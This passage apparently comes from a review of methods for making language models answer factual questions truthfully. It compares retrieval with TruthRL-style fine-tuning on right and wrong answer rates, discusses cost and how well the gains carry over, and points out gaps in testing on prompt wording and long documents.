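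The TruthRL experiments tested retrieval and fine-tuning, separately and together, on the same questions. Adding retrieval to the released Llama model raised right answers by 5.6 points but barely changed wrong ones. TruthRL without retrieval cut wrong answers by 32.6 points but did not increase right ones. Compared with using neither, using both raised right answers by 12.3 points and cut wrong ones by 34.3 points.

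Qwen2.5 7B gained more from retrieval alone, which raised right answers from 22.7% to 38.6% and cut wrong ones from 61.4% to 46.5%. Adding TruthRL training cut wrong answers further, to 14.6%, and left right answers almost unchanged at 37.6%. In both models, retrieval mainly supplied facts, while training mainly changed which questions the model answered.

This doesn't test whether fine-tuning could have taught the models the missing facts, because the test questions weren't in the training set. Becker and colleagues argue, citing earlier work, that retrieval or further training on large amounts of text is better suited to teaching facts. The experiments on forgetting support this argument.

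Retrieval is also easier to update and check than fine-tuning. A model trained on a guideline that is later withdrawn needs more training, which could damage its knowledge of other facts. Facts stored in a model's weights also come with no source.

The costs of fine-tuning and retrieval are harder to compare. One InfoMem training run took about 440 GPU-hours for a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times just to sort facts by familiarity. Retrieval avoids this initial computation but adds text to every prompt, so the computation it requires grows with use. None of these studies compared the total costs of the two approaches or measured whether users catch more errors with one than with the other.

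### New fields, wordings and lengths

TruthRL's gains carried over to question sets outside its training data. With retrieval, Llama's wrong answers on HotpotQA fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, while right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On school mathematics, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% with no loss of accuracy, in sharp contrast to R-Tuning. But the three other factual sets cover only general knowledge, and Wei and colleagues did not test law or medicine. Becker and colleagues' factual tests ask only for descriptions of a single person, place or thing, so they also provide little evidence about contracts.

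There is less evidence on prompt wording, and what exists is discouraging. The model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* depended on an explicit instruction to refuse, and specialist models can perform worse with familiar prompts, as MedGemma did. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues report whether their models still abstain on the same questions after a paraphrase.

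InfoMem's training inputs averaged about 30,000 tokens, and its gains on LongMemEval and CorpusQA came at 115,000 to 128,000 tokens. But the model read every document in short pieces, so this doesn't show that training helps a model that reads a whole document at once. None of the studies of refusal, abstention rewards or calibration described here reports results on long inputs. A model trained to abstain on short questions could still invent a clause when given a 200,000-token collection, or abstain when the clause is there.
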